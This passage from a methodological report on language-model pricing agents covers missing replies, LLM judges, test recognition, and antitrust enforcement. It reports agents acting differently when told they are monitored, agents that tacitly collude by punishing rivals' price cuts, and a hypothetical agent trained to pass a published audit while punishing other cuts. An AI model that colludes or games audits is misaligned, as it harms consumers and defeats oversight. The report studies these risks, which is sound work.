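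Missing answers can distort the score too, because an experimenter who ignores them could mistake a program's default for an agent's steady price. When gpt-oss-20b failed to give a readable price, Tran and Yu's program repeated the previous one. This happened in 7 to 17 per cent of replies, depending on the condition, mostly because the model ran out of space while reasoning. They estimate that repeating prices could have reduced the measured responses to price cuts by about a tenth. At high reasoning effort, more than half the replies had no price under a limit of 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so Tran and Yu raised the limit to 32,000.

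Choosing cases after seeing the results is legitimate if the claim stays narrow. Tran and Yu sensibly retested the two cartel-like GPT-5.2 sessions to find out whether the agents were enforcing those two cartels. The retest can't show how common such cartels are, and an interval computed from it doesn't account for how the sessions were chosen. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing down the selection rule first, for example to retest every session in which both prices stayed within two cents for 70 rounds, and then applying it to new sessions.

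For a similar reason, the report should include the number of tests. Across 140 tests of traders without instructions to punish, Tran and Yu found two responses significantly above zero, fewer than the roughly 3.5 expected by chance.

### Language models as judges

Many of these experiments use a second language model to label messages or reasoning, and the confidence intervals don't account for its mistakes. Tran and Yu checked their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on six yes-or-no questions about traders' notes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On five questions, the two human readers scored between 0.79 and 0.98.

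The sixth question was whether a trader reduced its order because a rival was present. The two people marking the notes agreed on 98 of 100, but their agreement corrected for chance was 0. One had marked two notes and the other none, and anyone who marked nothing would have agreed with the first person just as often. A high percentage of agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliable marking when the behaviour is rare.

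The lowest of the five scores, 0.79, came from the question about cooperation. Among 25 notes by traders told to punish breaches, one person found cooperation in all 25 and the other in 18. They disagreed about notes in which a trader checked whether its rival had broken their agreement but didn't mention the agreement itself. A clearer definition would probably fix this more easily than a better judge.

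The model judge flagged every note that either person had labelled as punishment, but a quarter of the notes it flagged were false alarms. It found only 37 per cent of the notes in which a trader tried to infer its rival's strategy. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 agreed much more closely with the human labels on that question, so a stronger judge can help. But the human sample was small, and one of the two people was an author of the study.

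Agrawal and colleagues separately analyzed how reliable their judge's coordination scores were. They withheld the sellers' messages from the judge so that an open proposal to fix prices couldn't decide the score by itself. But a seller planning a message may mention it in its reasoning, so the judge could still guess which sellers were able to send messages. The scores could also be consistent without being correct. A judge that always counts talk of "stable prices" as coordination will often be wrong, and only a comparison with careful human readers would expose the error.

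### What may not transfer to a real market

A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that public documents on antitrust, including papers like theirs, influence how language models set prices. If so, later models could learn to collude from antitrust cases. This is conjecture, and the researchers note that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents.

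GPT-4 cannot have been trained on the paper that reports its own sessions, though it may have been trained on Calvano and colleagues' 2020 article. GPT-5.2 may have been trained on both, perhaps including the prompt template. Its short-sighted agents settled almost exactly at the Nash price of 1.473, as theory predicts, but a model reproducing that number from the literature could have done the same. Changing the market would separate the two explanations. Lowering μ from 0.25 to 0.20 reduces the Nash price to 1.39, so an agent that still settled at 1.47 would appear to be reproducing the published number. Agrawal and colleagues took a related precaution by not naming the metal in their auctions, so that models couldn't rely on its real price.

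Training could link agents that never exchange a message if a provider trained a new model on records of earlier pricing sessions. Fish and colleagues ruled this out for their experiment by excluding their queries from training, but they leave open whether it could happen elsewhere.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. As of October 2026, no published pricing experiment appears to measure how often this happens. Some evidence suggests it would matter, because agents can behave differently when they believe someone is watching. Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and could revoke their licences. The average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. However, the treatment wasn't only a warning, because an overseer could also cut the sellers' messages to five characters after blatant collusion.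 When a chief executive also demanded high margins, monitoring made almost no difference ($96.16 with it and $96.26 without).

A model that recognizes it is being tested might set higher or lower prices than it otherwise would. It might behave well because it is being examined, or it might play the oligopoly game it knows from textbooks. To check for recognition, experimenters could search the agents' reasoning for words such as "simulation" and, after the session, ask a copy of each agent what it thinks the task is for. They could also compare results from a bare prompt with results from one that resembles an ordinary business system.

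The most obvious limit is the simulated market. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is simple and that they study a single time horizon. Keppo and colleagues provide direct evidence on the number of firms. Their agents charged only 3 per cent above the competitive level once there were five. Evidence on changing costs is much thinner. If costs change and firms can't see each other's, a price cut may just mean that a firm has found a cheaper supplier. An agent that matches every cut would then pass one firm's saving on to both firms' customers, and the experimenter could no longer call the first cut a defection.

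*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* responds to the objection that simple simulated markets are unrealistic. It points out that the objection applies to every simulation, and that nobody can measure excess profits in a real market where demand is unknown. It also argues that simple markets probably understate collusion, because real ones have stable competitors and predictable seasons that help firms coordinate. The first two points are good reasons to run simulations, but the third relies only on features that favour collusion. Uncertain demand and unequal costs, which the paper lists among the objections, can make collusion harder, so it is unknown whether simple markets understate or overstate it.

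Real competitors may also run different software. In a market with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that read the full price history with one that read a summary and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first kept returning to a high price but now and then cut it briefly to win sales, and the second learned to charge a little less. These swings can keep both firms' prices above cost, and sessions between identical agents would not have revealed the pattern. Calling a language model for every price is expensive, so firms may also prefer agents that update only occasionally. That design moved towards competitive prices when it played against copies of itself.

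Finally, a result applies only to the model version tested. Tran and Yu used dated versions for nearly all their commercial models, but eleven early runs used a general model name, which the provider can switch to a newer version at any time. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in the Arena suggests that even a careful result can soon stop describing the model a firm uses.

### Real prices and the competition authorities

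In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech on pricing algorithms given in San Francisco on May 14, 2026, Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, set out to explain where civil liability ends and criminal liability begins. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), his main point was that firms may not knowingly do through an algorithm what they could not do through a simple agreement. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* adds that prosecutors must meet the usual burden of proof by showing beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed.

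In civil cases, the department has gone further by arguing, under both the Biden and second Trump administrations, that competitors who share a pricing algorithm can fall under the per se rule, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*. This rule treats a practice as illegal without a detailed inquiry into its effects.

None of this covers two independent agents that match each other's price cuts without any agreement between their owners. A forced-cut test shows how software responds to a rival, which is not evidence that two companies agreed to anything. The test is more relevant to compliance. Fish and colleagues quote Glad as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a serious compliance programme requires someone to understand how the pricing technology works. A firm could gain that understanding by running a forced-cut test. But if it then kept using an agent that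 punished every cut, the test might also help to show that the firm knew what the agent was doing.

No competition authority appears to have said publicly whether it would rely on a simulated pricing test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that firms show from an agent's behaviour in representative situations that it does not undermine competition before they let it make market decisions. Bichler and colleagues advise authorities to look beyond an agent's prompt and underlying model, because how a firm deploys the agent also affects prices. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole set-up and lapse when any part of it changed. Tran and Yu add that designers can learn from a published test what an auditor will look for. A firm could, for instance, train an agent to ignore a single 10 per cent price cut and punish any other.

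Very little is known about language models that set real prices. Fish and colleagues cite Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu as evidence that firms have adopted generative AI for pricing, not that prices have risen as a result. A "generative AI pricing tool" might set a fare itself or only advise the person who does. In the commerce systems that Bichler and colleagues describe, an agent can prepare a price change for an operator to approve. An operator who rejects some changes could weaken or strengthen the agent's punishment of a rival.

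Broader data on AI pricing are inconclusive. Fish and colleagues cite a finding by Adams and co-authors that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But much of that period predates commercial language models, and firms whose markups were already growing may have been quicker to adopt AI pricing. Better evidence may be slow to appear because firms have a legal reason to keep quiet. One law firm advises clients to disclose nothing about their pricing algorithms, since regulators could interpret disclosure as a signal to competitors.

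### What a report of such a test should contain

- The prompts, model versions, dates and settings, including any limit on reply length, and what each agent could see, remember and send.
- The demand formula, costs, number of firms and benchmark prices, and whether they match a published experiment.
- The number of sessions and training seeds, how the experimenter chose that number, and the result of every session.
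- Intervals that treat the session or seed as one observation, with exact intervals for counts.
- The response to every forced cut, the response of a firm that cares only about current profit, and the results for agents known to punish.
- How often identical copies agreed without an intervention, and the average difference between them.
- The rounds averaged, the result for at least one other window, and the number of sessions still drifting at the end.
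- The share of replies without a usable price, and what the program did with them.
- Every condition and test, including those with no effect, and which cases the experimenter chose after seeing the results.
- For each label from a model judge, its agreement with at least two human readers, its misses and its false alarms.
- Any check for knowledge of the pricing literature or recognition of the test, or a statement that there was none.
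- The prices, messages, notes and random seeds, in a form that lets someone else rerun the analysis.
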